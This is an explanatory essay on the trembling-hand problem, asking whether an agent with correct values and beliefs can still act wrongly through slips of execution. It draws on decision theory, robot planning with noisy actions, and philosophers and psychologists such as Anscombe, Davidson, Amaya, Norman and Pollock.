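# The trembling-hand problem: can an agent with correct values and beliefs still act wrongly?

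## What does the claim say, and what is a trembling hand?

The trembling-hand problem concerns agents that decide on one act and carry out another. A nervous chess player means to move the knight but moves the bishop. A technician knows which switch to flip but flips the one next to it. Neither has to want the wrong thing or misunderstand the situation, so such cases pose a difficulty for the view that every wrong act comes from a wrong aim or a wrong belief. The problem belongs to the philosophy of action and to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it wants and believes. Computer scientists who write planning programs for robots also have to deal with it in practice.

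The term comes from game theory, where the economist Reinhard Selten set out the idea in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games* (1975). As Econlib explains, each player allows for a small probability that somebody's hand will tremble, and a solution of the game must still hold despite that.

The sufficiency claim is that an agent with correct values and correct beliefs will act rightly. Its plausibility depends on what "act rightly" means. On the decision reading, the agent will decide rationally. On the act reading, it will also do what it rationally decided to do, so its act will also be right. On the outcome reading, which is the strongest, things will turn out well.

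The Miners Problem, which opens the course text *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, is a standard example of how the right decision can differ from the choice with the best outcome. Rising water threatens ten miners who are all in one of two shafts, and you do not know which. You have enough sandbags to block one shaft. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten miners, blocking the wrong one kills all ten, and blocking neither fills both shafts halfway and drowns the shortest miner. If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one leads to five deaths on average, and blocking neither leads to one. An agent that cares only about how many miners live should therefore block neither, although it knows that blocking one of the shafts would save everyone. The text distinguishes what you should do given all the facts from what you should do given your information, and it is about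 the latter.

"Correct beliefs" is similarly ambiguous. If the phrase meant a true and complete picture of the world, the agent would know where the miners are, and the outcome reading would seem much more plausible. But no real agent has such a picture. The sufficiency claim is worth discussing under a more modest standard, by which an agent's beliefs are correct if it is as confident of each thing as its evidence warrants.

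Decision theorists put all this into numbers. A utility function U gives the value of each outcome to the agent. Credences, written Cr, are degrees of belief between 0 and 1, which the agent spreads over the possible states of the world. The expected utility of an act a is the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the credence in the state that would produce it:

EU(a) = Σₛ Cr(s) · U(a, s)

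The sum runs over the states s, and U(a, s) is the utility of what happens if the agent does a in state s. On this theory, a rational agent always picks an option with the greatest expected utility. The course text applies the formula to a mushroom that is either a delicacy (credence 0.8, utility +1) or a death cap (credence 0.2, utility −100). Eating it has an expected utility of 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · (−100) = −19.2. Going hungry has an expected utility of −1, so a rational agent leaves the mushroom alone.

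The formula uses the letter a both for the act the agent decides on and for the act it then performs. These can differ, so we write a for the intended act and a′ for the performed act. The error distribution, err(a′ | a), gives the probability that an agent that intends a performs a′. *The Trembling-Hand Problem for LTLf Planning* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a study of how a robot should plan when it may do the wrong thing by mistake, gives an example with three available acts. An agent that intends the first act performs it with probability 0.9, and performs the other two with probabilities 0.04 and 0.06. A perfectly reliable agent performs the intended act with probability 1.

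An agent makes an execution error when it does something other than what it intended and no false belief or wrong value explains the difference. Here, "tremble" means an execution error modelled as a chance event with a stated probability, and "slip" means the psychological event in a person, such as pressing the wrong button.

### Five ways to go wrong at a control panel

Suppose an agent faces a panel with three buttons. Pressing green is worth 10, pressing blue is worth 8, and pressing red is worth −100. Red is right beside green, and when the agent reaches for green, its finger lands on red with some small probability ε. So err(red | green) = ε and err(green | green) = 1 − ε. Blue is far enough from the other two that the agent always hits it when reaching for it, so err(blue | blue) = 1. If the agent always pressed the button it intended to press, green would be the best choice.

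Suppose the agent loses 100. It might have pressed red on purpose because it has the wrong values and enjoys the alarm that the red button sets off. Or it might have had a false belief, because somebody swapped the coloured caps overnight and the button that looked green was wired as the red one. Neither case is a counterexample to the sufficiency claim, because the agent didn't have both correct values and correct beliefs.

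Weakness of will is a more serious problem for the claim. The agent judges that green is best but intentionally presses red because it cannot resist finding out what happens. Its values and beliefs may be correct, though one might insist that the temptation is itself a wrong value. The agent's intention conflicts with its judgement, so the decision is already irrational before the hand moves.

A bad outcome can also come from bad luck. The agent presses green, as it should, and a one-in-a-million fault in the wiring produces the loss. The course text gives a medical example. During a smallpox outbreak, a doctor recommends vaccinating an infant, knowing that the vaccine kills around one child in a million, and the infant dies. The recommendation was right given what the doctor knew but wrong given what happened. A case like this is a problem only for the outcome reading of the sufficiency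 claim.

In the last case, which is the one the trembling-hand problem is about, the agent decides on green, reaches for green, and hits red. Its values, beliefs and decision are all correct, but it performs the worst act on the panel. This is a counterexample to the act reading of the claim but not to the decision reading. Correct beliefs about its own hand don't prevent the error. An agent that knows ε is one in a hundred and still reaches for green will hit red, on average, once in a hundred tries.

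People seem to make much the same separation when they watch someone else make a mistake. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin et al., 2021) presents a computer model of an observer who allows for mistaken goals, plans and actions. Someone stacking lettered blocks to spell a word has a mistaken goal if they think "pear" is spelled "paer". A mistaken plan comes from not thinking far enough ahead, as when people lock themselves out because they never thought of their keys. This can't happen with the panel, where the task ends after one press, but it is another way for a decision to fail in longer tasks. A mistaken action is an error in execution, such as accidentally dropping a block.

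In one of the experiments, participants watched animations of an agent crossing a maze towards one of three gems, some of them behind locked doors, and said at intervals which gem they thought it was after. The analysis covered 18 people and 16 animations. This experiment left out mistaken goals, and the model with both plan and action mistakes had a correlation of 0.87 with the average human judgement. A version without action mistakes did much worse on the animations that contained false steps. On those animations, though, the models that allowed only for noise in the actions did slightly better than the model with both kinds of mistake.

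Many missteps could come from more than one kind of mistake, so the researchers designed the animations to make one kind the likelier explanation. They note, for example, that someone who takes one step out of the house and turns back for the keys has perhaps just slipped, while someone who turns back at the bus stop has more likely planned badly. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that people use the distinction in clear cases, but it doesn't show how well they do when the kind of mistake is ambiguous.

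### Where the finger lands

An error distribution specifies both how often an agent errs and which acts it performs instead, and researchers have made quite different choices about the second. In the model of Alanqary and colleagues, an agent that errs picks at random among all the other available acts. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) models two players who each either cooperate or defect, so an error can only produce the opposite act. Each player's intended act flips with probability ε, independently of the other's. If ε is 0.05, both players act as intended in 0.95² of the rounds, or about 90 per cent. The model keeps ε below one half, since at one half the performed act would carry no information about the intention.

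Random choice among the alternatives is a poor model of errors on a panel of buttons because it ignores distance. If an agent reaching for green errs 5 per cent of the time and its errors fall evenly on the other buttons, it hits blue as often as red, however far away blue is. *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) makes errors depend on distance. A player aims at a target but sometimes carries out a nearby alternative, and the probability of each alternative is multiplied by a constant factor q for each step away from the target. If red is at position 1, green at position 2 and blue at position 6, and q is 0.05, a reach for green lands on red 4.8 per cent of the time and on blue about six times in a million. A reach for blue lands on red about three times in ten million, which is rare enough to treat as zero in the panel example.

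A model can also leave out the probabilities and list only which mistakes can happen. *Belief Revision with Sensing and Fallible Actions* (Delgrande and Levesque, 2012) does this for an agent at a row of buttons. An agent that believes it has pushed one button may in fact have pushed that one or an immediate neighbour. In another version, the agent is infallible while the light is on and can miss by one button when it is off. So err(a′ | a) is strictly shorthand for a probability that also depends on the state of the world. Yu and colleagues include the state in their notation for this reason. They also let the error rate differ between acts. For example, a robot that chooses to do nothing never does something else by mistake.

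Delgrande and Levesque are mainly interested in what such an agent believes afterwards. In their example, three switches are off, and the agent tries to flip the centre one but inadvertently flips the left one. It now falsely believes that the left switch is off, because it updated its beliefs to match the act it thought it was doing. If it then checks the left switch, it learns that the switch is on and that it must have flipped the wrong one. This false belief is a result of the error, so it cannot have caused it. However, the example is not a clear case of a tremble, because Delgrande and Levesque suggest bad lighting as the reason for the mistake. An agent in bad light may have mistaken the left switch for the centre one, in which case it had a false belief before it acted and did not tremble at all. Their formalism represents which act can occur in place of which, but not the reason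 for the substitution.

### A fault in the agent or a fault in the world?

Yu and colleagues also distinguish their problem from older work on noisy effectors (the motors and grippers with which a robot acts on things). In their problem, the agent means to instruct one action but instructs another by mistake, because of some fault or imprecision in how it selects actions. The world then carries out the mistaken instruction exactly. In the work on noisy effectors, the agent gives the right instruction and the execution is inexact. For example, Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque (1999), in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, describe a robot that tries to move 0.7 metres towards a wall and ends up moving 0.8. They represent each such move with two numbers, the nominal distance, which the robot controls, and the actual distance, which it does not directly control.

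If the fault lies in the agent, the agent did the wrong thing, which counts against the sufficiency claim. But if it lies in the world, one can say that the agent did the right thing and had bad luck, so the case is not a counterexample to the act reading.

The same event often fits both descriptions. In Yu and colleagues' main example, a robot builds an arch out of blocks, and its trembling hand makes it pick up the wrong block or put a block down in the wrong place. They say the cause may be drifting, which sounds like a mechanical fault. A robot that issues the correct command and drifts off target is hard to distinguish from the robot that overshoots on its way to the wall.

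For the purpose of choosing a plan, an unreliable agent in a reliable world is also mathematically equivalent to a reliable agent in a suitably unreliable world. Yu and colleagues show this for the case where the world itself is predictable by moving the agent's error probabilities into the world. They construct a Markov decision process, a standard model in which each act leads to various next states with fixed probabilities. If the agent intends a and has a 4 per cent chance of instructing a′, then in the new model a itself has a 4 per cent chance of leading wherever a′ would have led. They prove that the best strategy in the converted problem is also the best in the original, and vice versa. An observer could tell the two cases apart only from a record of the agent's instructions.

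Whether an error counts as a tremble also depends on where the agent ends. When a person's finger overshoots the green button, most people would say that the person pressed red. When an operator types "green" and a remote arm presses red, they would probably blame the arm, although the operator and the arm together make up a system that pressed the wrong button. A workable convention for the panel is that the performed act is pressing whichever button goes down, and whatever the wiring does next is part of the outcome. An overshooting finger then counts as a tremble, and a short circuit counts as bad luck. This convention is broader than the one Yu and colleagues adopt, because it would also count it as a tremble when a faulty arm turns a correct command into the wrong press.

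### Bias and variance

Some execution errors repeat themselves and others scatter. Suppose that a robot like the one that overshoots makes four attempts to move 70 centimetres and in fact moves 80, 74, 78 and 72 (these figures are invented). Its errors are 10, 4, 8 and 2 centimetres. The bias is the average error, which is 6. The variance measures how far the attempts scatter around their own average of 76: the deviations are 4, −2, 2 and −4, and the average of their squares is 10. The mean squared error, the average of the squared errors themselves, is (100 + 16 + 64 + 4) / 4 = 46. These quantities always stand in the same relation:

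mean squared error = bias² + variance

In this case 46 = 36 + 10. If the robot's error does not depend on the distance, its operator can remove the 36 by asking for 64 centimetres when they want 70, but no change to the command will remove the 10.

Variance is at best a rough sign of trembling, and bias is at best a rough sign of wrong values or beliefs. A finger that always lands a centimetre too far to the right has a bias and no variance, but its misses are still execution errors. An agent whose opinion about the buttons changes from one minute to the next will press different buttons at different times, even if its finger never slips.

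An unbiased hand also doesn't guarantee unbiased results. Suppose the finger strays equally often to the left and right of green, with red on one side and bare metal, worth nothing, on the other. The finger's average position is then exactly right, but the average payoff is below 10 because a miss on either side is worth less than a hit.

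## Is a slip a separate kind of error, or a hidden error of belief or desire?

The agent that reaches for green and hits red is a counterexample to the act reading of the sufficiency claim only if no false belief or wrong value explains the miss. We can't settle by definition whether such misses occur. A defender of the claim can say that close inspection of any supposed slip will reveal a mistaken belief or a competing desire behind it.

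The classic defence comes from Plato's dialogue *Protagoras*, where Socrates argues that what people call being overcome by pleasure is ignorance, and that nobody willingly goes towards what they believe to be bad. Most people think that someone can know which course is best and still not take it, because pleasure overcomes them. But Socrates thinks most people also assume that the good is simply the pleasant. On that assumption, someone overcome by pleasure is overcome by good, which can only mean that they accepted a larger harm in return for a smaller good. Nobody would knowingly make that trade, so they must have measured wrongly. Nearby pleasures look bigger than distant ones, much as nearby objects do, and a person who had mastered the art of measuring them would not be fooled.

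Socrates' argument works with any single scale of value, including expected utility, not just pleasure. But its conclusion is about what people go towards willingly, and the agent at the panel measured correctly and willingly went towards green, but missed. Even if the argument is sound, it supports only the decision reading of the sufficiency claim. The act reading also needs the premise that people do what they set out to do, and Socrates gives no argument for that.

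Donald Davidson's essay *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?* (1970) breaks the Socratic view into two principles. The first is that if an agent wants to do x more than y, and believes itself free to do either, it will intentionally do x if it does either intentionally. The second is that if an agent judges that x would be better than y, it wants to do x more than y. Together they imply that nobody intentionally does y while judging that x is better and available, yet weak-willed people seem to do exactly this. Davidson answers that the weak-willed person judges x better in light of all the reasons, but never reaches the outright judgement that x is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he did not strictly commit himself to the principles as worded, though it reads him as holding that nobody can intentionally act against an outright judgement.

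A slip at the panel needs no such solution. For Davidson, an act can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. In one of his examples, a naval officer sinks the Bismarck, thinking it is the Tirpitz. He intentionally sinks the approaching ship but doesn't intentionally sink the Bismarck. Similarly, the agent at the panel intentionally reaches for a button but doesn't intentionally press red. Since it doesn't intentionally press green either, the first principle implies nothing about which button it presses. Both principles can be true of an agent that loses 100. Unlike the officer, who had a false belief about the ship, the agent had no false belief about the buttons.

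### Butter and margarine

The best-known philosophical example of an error in execution is in §32 of Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man goes shopping with a list from his wife, while a detective follows him and records what he buys. Suppose the man buys margarine. If the list has "butter" on it, the mistake is in what he did, and changing the list would not correct it. If the detective's record has "butter" on it, the mistake is in the record. Anscombe borrows a remark from Aristotle's pupil Theophrastus to describe the shopper's error as a mistake of performance, not of judgement. She adds a case very close to the panel example, in which someone says "Now I press Button A" and presses Button B.

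As Frost (2012) observes, readers usually explain the distinction by "direction of fit". A belief that doesn't match the world is at fault, but when the world doesn't match an intention, the fault is in what the agent did. The example shows that an act can be mistaken by the standard of the agent's own intention even when nothing is wrong with the intention, but it doesn't show what caused the mistake. The shopper may have misread the label on the margarine and so had a false belief, although the thing to correct is still the shopping and not the list. The case of the two buttons is a better counterexample to the sufficiency claim because nothing in it suggests a misreading. But Anscombe doesn't explain how such a mistake happens, and Amaya, in *Agency and Mistakes*, complains that she casually dismissed performance mistakes as the "rare exception".

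Anscombe returns to Theophrastus' remark in §45, a passage that readers still dispute. She holds that people know what they are intentionally doing without having to observe it, and she calls this practical knowledge. Her example is someone writing "I am a fool" on a blackboard. She says the writer's knowledge would have been the same if something had gone wrong with the chalk and no words had appeared. It is hard to see how anyone could know that they are writing something when they aren't.

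In *The Content of Practical Knowledge*, Chen (2021) defends the remark as it stands. The writer failed at writing "I am a fool", and Chen argues that the writer's practical knowledge makes this the right description of the failure. Without that knowledge, there would be nothing in particular that the writer had failed to do. What the writer knows has the form "I am doing X", which doesn't imply that X gets finished, just as someone can be crossing a road and never reach the other side. In *Practical Knowledge of What Happens*, Özaltun (2016) thinks it is a mistake to read the passage as separating the knowledge from events, because Anscombe's point was that agents know what actually happens when they act. She cites John McDowell, who insists that an agent has practical knowledge only if what the agent says is happening really is happening.

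On McDowell's condition, the agent at the panel that thinks "I am pressing green" is wrong about what it is doing, so every unnoticed slip involves a false belief. But the false belief results from the error rather than causing it, as with Delgrande and Levesque's agent at the switches. One could defend the sufficiency claim by requiring correct beliefs to include a true belief about what one is doing, but this makes the claim trivial, since an agent whose belief that it is pressing green is true must be pressing green.

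### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Psychologists have studied these errors by collecting examples. In *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), Norman examined roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection, and defined a slip as an action the person did not intend. Most later writers use the division in James Reason's *Human Error* (1990). In a mistake, the person does what they planned, but the plan is wrong, as when a traveller boards a plane to London, Ontario, thinking that it goes to London, England. In a slip or a lapse, the plan is fine but the execution fails. Slips are visible in what the person does, as when one of Norman's subjects meant to pour orange juice into a glass but poured it into the coffee cup beside it. Lapses are failures of memory, as when someone stares into the refrigerator and wonders why they are there. Norman counts lapses as slips too.

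In a diary study Reason published in 1979, 35 volunteers spent two weeks writing down each time they did something they had not meant to do. They recorded 433 such errors, about twelve each, or nearly one a day, so these errors are not rare exceptions. The largest group, about 40 per cent, involved forgetting or misremembering what one had done or meant to do. One person, for example, started to pour a second kettle of boiling water into a pot of freshly made tea. The true number of errors was probably higher, because people can record only the errors they notice, and, as Norman points out, someone who forgets both an act and the intention to do it has little to alert them. The diaries also don't show what share of actions go wrong, because nobody counted the ones that went as intended.

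Norman explains the errors with a model of how people get from an intention to an act. The intention activates a schema, a unit of stored knowledge that can control movement, and this activates further schemas for the parts of the task. Each schema runs when it is active enough and the situation matches its trigger conditions closely enough. His example is a drive from the university to the fish store, which is almost the same as his drive home except for a turn. He has to set up a special schema for the turn. If it isn't active enough when he gets to the junction, he follows the more familiar route and finds himself "home, fishless". Norman calls this a capture error. The explanation doesn't require him to have a false belief about where the fish store is.

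Norman's classification also includes a different kind of slip, the mode error, in which the person misjudges the situation. Early text editors had one mode for entering text and another for giving commands, and people often typed text while the editor was in command mode. Norman says that in such cases the person forms the intention and carries it out properly but has misclassified the situation. A mode error is therefore usually an error of belief, even though psychologists call it a slip, and such cases do not count against the sufficiency claim.

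### Acting against an intention one still has

The philosopher Santiago Amaya has made the most sustained case that slips are a separate kind of error. His paper "Slips" (2013) defines them as actions contrary to a governing intention. *The Argument from Slips* (2015) explains how an intention can govern an action without producing the intended one, using the example of someone who has recently moved and, after a hard day's work, drives to their old house. The driver still intends to go home. That intention got them into the car and keeps them driving, and if they had dropped it, they would not be making a mistake. But the intention doesn't settle which way to turn at each junction. The driver knows the way to the new house, but only part of what a tired person knows comes to mind in time, and habit fills in the rest.

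This also explains why slips are usually close to the right act. The driver goes to the old house rather than an uncle's because the old house is where the drive home used to end. In slips of the tongue, people nearly always substitute a word of the same grammatical category, often with a related meaning.

Amaya's *Out of Habit* (2020) applies the account to a killing. On 1 January 2009, on a railway platform in Oakland, California, the police officer Johannes Mehserle warned Oscar Grant that he would tase him if he kept resisting arrest. Mehserle then pinned Grant down, drew his gun and shot him dead. The gun was on his right side and the taser on his left, positioned so that drawing it required a quite different movement, and the prosecution argued that he could not reasonably have confused them. The defence argued that he had practised drawing from the right holster for many hours and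 had only a few hours of taser training. Officers could not bring their guns to that training, so none had practised with both weapons on the belt.

Amaya relies on the court record and grants that the truth about Mehserle's state of mind may be different. Some details do fit a slip better than an intention to shoot. Mehserle moved back before he fired, which makes sense with a taser because tasers don't work at extremely close range. He also pulled the trigger once, although officers learn to fire a gun two or three times in succession. These parts of what he did were right for a taser, and the draw was right for a gun. (Whether someone is to blame for a slip is a separate question.)

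The case is a problem for the claim that Davidson's principles don't apply to slips. On Amaya's account, Mehserle did not intentionally shoot Grant, but he did intentionally draw the weapon from his right holster. He knew that the taser was in the left one. If that knowledge amounts to a judgement that drawing from the left was better, then he intentionally did what he judged to be worse, and at least one of the principles is false. Amaya welcomes such a conclusion, and argues in "Slips" that intentional action doesn't always reveal what the agent prefers. A follower of Davidson could reply that Mehserle did not compare the two holsters at the time, and so did not judge that drawing from the left was better. According to Amaya, other philosophers argue that a slip isn't intentional under any description. The finger that overshoots green causes less trouble, because the agent didn't intentionally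 move it to red under any description.

### Could there be a false belief in every slip?

The simplest reductive reply is that Mehserle briefly believed that his taser was on his right. Amaya objects that a belief can lead to different actions, depending on what else the person thinks and wants. If Mehserle had believed that the taser was on his right, and had then decided to use his gun, he should have reached to his left for the gun. Or, since he knew that he carried the taser for a cross-draw, he might have reached for the right holster with his left hand. Slips rarely produce such new behaviour. In the psychologists' data, the person tends to replace the intended act with one they have rehearsed more.

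Amaya also argues that false beliefs and slips have different remedies. Evidence tends to correct a false belief, but learning that a habit is dangerous doesn't remove the habit. The officers confused the two weapons even though their instructors had explicitly warned them about it. Retraining works better than warnings, as does a physical barrier that blocks the routine. Yet once someone notices a slip, such as writing last year's date on a cheque in January, they need no evidence or argument to see that it was a mistake.

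The first objection is weaker than it looks, because a belief that lasts for a second has hardly any time to combine with other beliefs, and Amaya admits that some beliefs are too short-lived to do so. Nobody can check what Mehserle would have done in that second if he had wanted his gun. Some philosophers also think that minds are divided into fragments, so a belief may operate in one kind of situation but not in others. Amaya answers that such fragments tend to merge when the person gets the right information, whereas habits do not change.

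The evidence about rehearsal is harder for the defender to explain away. They could say that the habit produces a false belief, which then produces the act. But the belief would have to match the person's history of practice in every detail, and the habit explains the act just as well without it. The only remaining reason to suppose the belief existed is that the sufficiency claim requires it.

Inattention is a more plausible explanation of many slips, and both Norman and Amaya give it a large role. However, it isn't a false belief or a wrong value. If someone had asked Norman at the junction where the fish store was, he could have told them. To treat inattention as an error of belief, the defender has to say that a belief counts only if it comes to mind when the agent needs it. This would cover slips that come from habit, but having correct beliefs would then require memory and attention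 that never fail, which is much more than matching confidence to the evidence. It also wouldn't cover an agent that stares at the green button, thinks of nothing else, and still hits red.

The last version of the reply is Freud's view that slips come from emotionally threatening motives that people keep in their minds. While leading a conference discussion, Norman said that a talk "tells us nothing of the reputation" when he meant "representation". He accepts that he may have been worried about the speaker's reputation. But the two words also begin and end alike and are both nouns, and he thinks that most slips have several causes like this. A hidden desire may sometimes influence which slip a person makes, but it is harder to find one when somebody who has been playing cards counts pages at a copying machine as "8, 9, 10, Jack, Queen, King".

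Slips and temptation also differ in how people respond once they notice the error. Someone who has put the lid of the sugar bowl on a coffee cup just moves it, while someone who breaks a resolution not to drink may notice straight away and still want the drink. If a competing desire does explain an act, the defender is right about that act, and it belongs with weakness of will or wrong values. Working out how often this happens is partly a statistical problem of telling noise from preference.

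One could instead accept that the slip involved no false belief or desire, but deny that it was an act. A sneeze that knocks over a glass isn't an act, so it is no objection to the view that good values and beliefs lead to right action. In an example of Davidson's, a climber wants to be rid of the man on his rope, and the thought makes him so nervous that he loses his grip. This isn't an act either, because his nerves loosened his hand. Amaya replies that slips are different because the agent's intention shapes what the agent does. Slips are also easier to stop than true interference. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. They slow down or make errors even when they know what to expect, whereas awareness of an imminent slip is typically enough to prevent it.

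This reply works well for Mehserle and the driver, but less well for a finger that strays a centimetre to one side, because no habit or half-remembered plan steers it there. The defender therefore does best with separate replies for habits and unsteady fingers. A driver who takes the wrong turn clearly acts, but the defender can dispute what the driver believed at that moment. When an agent overshoots green and presses red, it clearly has no false belief about the buttons, so the defender can instead argue that the press was something that happened to the agent. This second defence fails if the performed act is, by convention, pressing whichever button goes down, and the overshooting finger is then the cleaner counterexample to the act reading.

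### Is skill a kind of knowledge?

If an agent can know what is best and still fail to do it, perhaps what it lacks is knowledge of how to do it. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that knowing how to do something is a form of knowing that something is the case. On their view, if someone knows how to ride a bicycle, there is some way of riding that they know is a way for them to ride. This position, called intellectualism, would allow the sufficiency claim to account for skill, since a skilled agent would simply be one with more true beliefs of the right kind.

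In *Intellectualism about Knowledge How and Slips*, Felix (2020) argues that slips refute intellectualism, the view that knowing how to do something reduces to knowing that something is the case. A person who slips is still using knowledge of how to do something, such as how to drive to their old house, but they meant to use different knowledge and are under the illusion that they are using it. So there are two levels of knowing how, one that guides the act and one that the person intends to guide it. Felix finds no such split in knowing that something is the case, and concludes that knowing how can't be reduced to it.

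The last step is doubtful. Someone who writes the wrong year on a cheque in January knows that the year has changed but doesn't use that knowledge, which looks like much the same split. An intellectualist can say that people can have any kind of knowledge without using it. But this answer doesn't help the sufficiency claim, because if skill is knowledge, someone can have all the knowledge a task requires and still do it wrongly.

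More skill doesn't necessarily prevent this either. Beginners fumble because they lack ability, whereas a slip tends to go smoothly and would often have been right if the person had intended something slightly different. Amaya calls slips signs of a "misplaced competence". Practice makes a routine fluent, but also more likely to take over in the wrong place. For example, someone can drive to the old house out of habit only because they once learned the way.

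## Does decision theory assume that whatever is chosen gets done?

The formula for expected utility gives pressing green a value of 10, however unsteady the agent's hand is. It averages over what might happen if the agent presses green. An agent whose finger lands on red has not pressed green, so the average leaves out the possibility of a slip. Used this way, the formula ranks acts as if the agent were certain to perform whichever one it chose.

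The philosopher John Pollock called this assumption action omnipotence. His *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence* (2002) introduces it with someone choosing between going to a film and staying at home with a book. They would enjoy the film more, but they can only get there by bus and think there is a 50 per cent chance of a bus strike. Suppose the film is worth 10, the book 7, and a wasted walk to the bus stop 0 (these figures are invented). Going to the film has an expected value of 10, because this figure assumes that they get there. The possible strike doesn't change it, even though it matters to the decision. Setting out for the film has an expected value of only 0.5 · 10 + 0.5 · 0 = 5, so they should read the book.

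The problem is easy to miss because decision theory handles a very similar kind of uncertainty well. The book chapter *Decision Problems* also starts with a bus example, in which you can walk to an appointment, worth 1, or take the bus, worth 3 if traffic is light and 0 if it is heavy. If light and heavy traffic are equally likely, the bus has an expected value of 1.5, so you should take it. But traffic only affects what happens once you are on the bus, whereas a strike affects whether you get on at all. The chapter defines options as actions that agents are capable of performing, so it assumes that you will get on the bus if you choose to.

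We could try to treat the strike like the traffic. In the statistician Leonard Savage's framework, which the chapter describes, an act is a function that assigns a consequence to each possible state of the world. We could add a state in which there is a strike and ask what taking the bus leads to in that state. But nobody takes the bus in that state, so we have to relabel the act as *trying* to take the bus. Pollock says that practical decision analysts do this, and he doesn't object to it as a way of getting the right answer. But he doubts that it can rescue the theory in general, because it works only if there is something an agent can't fail to do.

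### Is there anything an agent can't fail to do?

By Pollock's definition, an agent can perform an act infallibly if the probability that it is able to try is 1 and the probability that it succeeds if it tries is also 1. He considers several kinds of act and finds none that meets this condition.

A theory of choice should apply to acts that take many steps, such as going to a film, because people do have to choose between such acts, for example between making coffee and working in the garden. Restricting the theory to simpler acts would also require a clear line between simple and complicated acts, but they lie on a continuum from wiggling a finger, through making a cup of coffee, to saving the world.

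A more precise version of this reply restricts the theory to basic acts, which people don't perform by doing something else. Someone turns on a light by flipping a switch, and flips the switch by moving a finger, but they don't normally move the finger by doing anything else. Pollock points out that moving a finger isn't always basic, because someone whose finger is paralysed can move it with the other hand. Even the simplest movement can also fail. Suppose that in ten minutes you can earn $10 by wiggling your left index finger or $100 by wiggling your right one, but the right one is paralysed and you don't know whether it will have recovered by then. If your options are the movements themselves, you should choose to wiggle the right finger even if it almost certainly won't move. If your options are attempts, trying with the right finger is worth $100 · p, where p is the probability that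 it moves when you try, so you should choose it only if p is greater than 0.1.

Pollock used to think that attempts were the infallible acts that decision theory needs, but he now argues that people can't always try. Suppose someone shows you a wooden block, burns it in an incinerator, and asks you to paint it red. If you know that the block is gone, nothing you could do would count as trying to paint it. But if you wrongly believed that it was sitting in front of some paint sprayers, you could try to paint it by switching them on. So whether you can try depends on what you believe when the time comes. There is always some delay between a decision and an act, and your beliefs may change in the meantime, so you can't be certain when you decide that you will be able to try.

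This objection is sound, but it matters much less at the control panel. An agent whose finger is hovering over the buttons can be almost certain that it will be able to reach for the green one, but not that its finger will land there.

Pollock also rejects the idea that the options are decisions. He mentions a doubt about whether an addicted smoker can decide to stop smoking, but he thinks a more serious problem is that decisions have consequences of their own. His wife might be angry if he decided to run for Congress, though she might get excited if he actually ran, so he thinks one shouldn't judge running by the effects of deciding to run. He also says he often decides to do something, such as going to the grocery store, but never does it because other tasks distract him. His failure to follow through makes the decision less valuable, but he thinks it has no bearing on whether he should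 go.

### How Pollock evaluates an act that might fail

If no act is infallible, one can keep ordinary acts as the options and change the way of evaluating them. Pollock gets to his own measure by correcting a series of simpler ones. One might start by multiplying the value of the act by the chance of success:

EV(A) · PROB(A/try-A)

Here EV is expected value, which we have been calling expected utility, and the slash means "given". The formula gives the right answer for the paralysed finger, but it ignores the bad effects of failing. For example, someone who tries to move a boulder with a pry bar may fail and pull a back muscle. We should therefore use EV(try-A), the average value of everything that might happen if the agent tries, whether or not it succeeds.

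But the agent may not even be able to try. In one of Pollock's examples, a player in a war game plans an attack with an aeroplane that the opponent may destroy first. The obvious correction is to multiply by the probability of being able to try:

EV(try-A) · PROB(can-try-A)

This gives the wrong answer in the following case. You will get $10 whatever you do. Doing A would earn you another $10, and you would certainly succeed if you tried, but there is only a 50 per cent chance that you will be able to try. Doing B would certainly earn you another $1. You should choose A, because an even chance of an extra $10 is better than a certain extra $1. But the formula halves the whole $20 you would have after doing A, wrongly discounting the $10 you will get anyway, so A scores $10 and B scores $11.

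Pollock therefore discounts only what the attempt adds compared with "nil", which means doing none of the alternatives. A now scores 0.5 · (20 − 10) = 5 and B scores 1 · (11 − 10) = 1, so A ranks higher.

The comparison needs one more adjustment. Suppose you have a one-in-a-million chance of winning a $20 note in a lottery, and the act in question is turning the note round in your hand. You can try this only if you have won, so EV(try-A) is $20, while the expected value of doing nothing is close to zero. The difference is nearly $20, even though turning the note round gains you nothing. The right comparison is with doing nothing *when you could have tried*, in which case you would also have the $20. This gives a difference of zero, as it should. Pollock's final measure is:

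PROB(can-try-A) · [EV(try-A) − EV(nil/can-try-A)]

He admits that this looks rather ad hoc, and justifies it by showing that it is equivalent to something simpler. If you might not be able to try, then choosing A amounts to adopting the policy "try to do A if you can try, and otherwise do nothing". Let p be the probability that you can try. The expected value of the policy is:

p · EV(try-A) + (1 − p) · EV(nil/can't-try-A)

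The expected value of doing nothing in either case is:

p · EV(nil/can-try-A) + (1 − p) · EV(nil/can't-try-A)

The second terms are identical, so subtracting one line from the other leaves Pollock's measure. The value of doing nothing is the same for every act, so ranking acts by the measure gives the same order as ranking the corresponding policies by expected value. In the dollar example, the policy for A is worth 0.5 · 20 + 0.5 · 10 = $15 and the policy for B is worth $11. The $4 difference matches the difference between the acts' scores of 5 and 1.

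### Doing something else instead

Pollock's examples are mostly failures to act. The bus doesn't come, or the finger doesn't move. When an agent trembles, it does something else instead, which may be much worse than doing nothing. However, EV(try-A) covers both cases because it includes everything that might follow from the attempt. For the panel, we can divide it up according to which act the agent ends up performing:

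EV(try-a) = Σₐ′ err(a′ | a) · EV(a′)

This assumes that trying has no downside in itself and that pressing a given button has the same value whether the agent does it on purpose or by mistake. The formula also covers a finger that fails to move, if we count doing nothing as one of the acts a′.

Suppose the agent hits red once in a hundred times when it reaches for green. Reaching for green then has an expected value of 0.99 · 10 + 0.01 · (−100) = 8.9. The first measure Pollock rejected, EV(A) · PROB(A/try-A), gives 0.99 · 10 = 9.9. This would be correct if every miss hit bare metal, but it leaves out the average loss of 1 from pressing red. The agent can always try, so PROB(can-try-A) is 1 and doesn't change the result. Pollock's measure can therefore account for trembles, and with a high enough error rate it will rank a different button higher.

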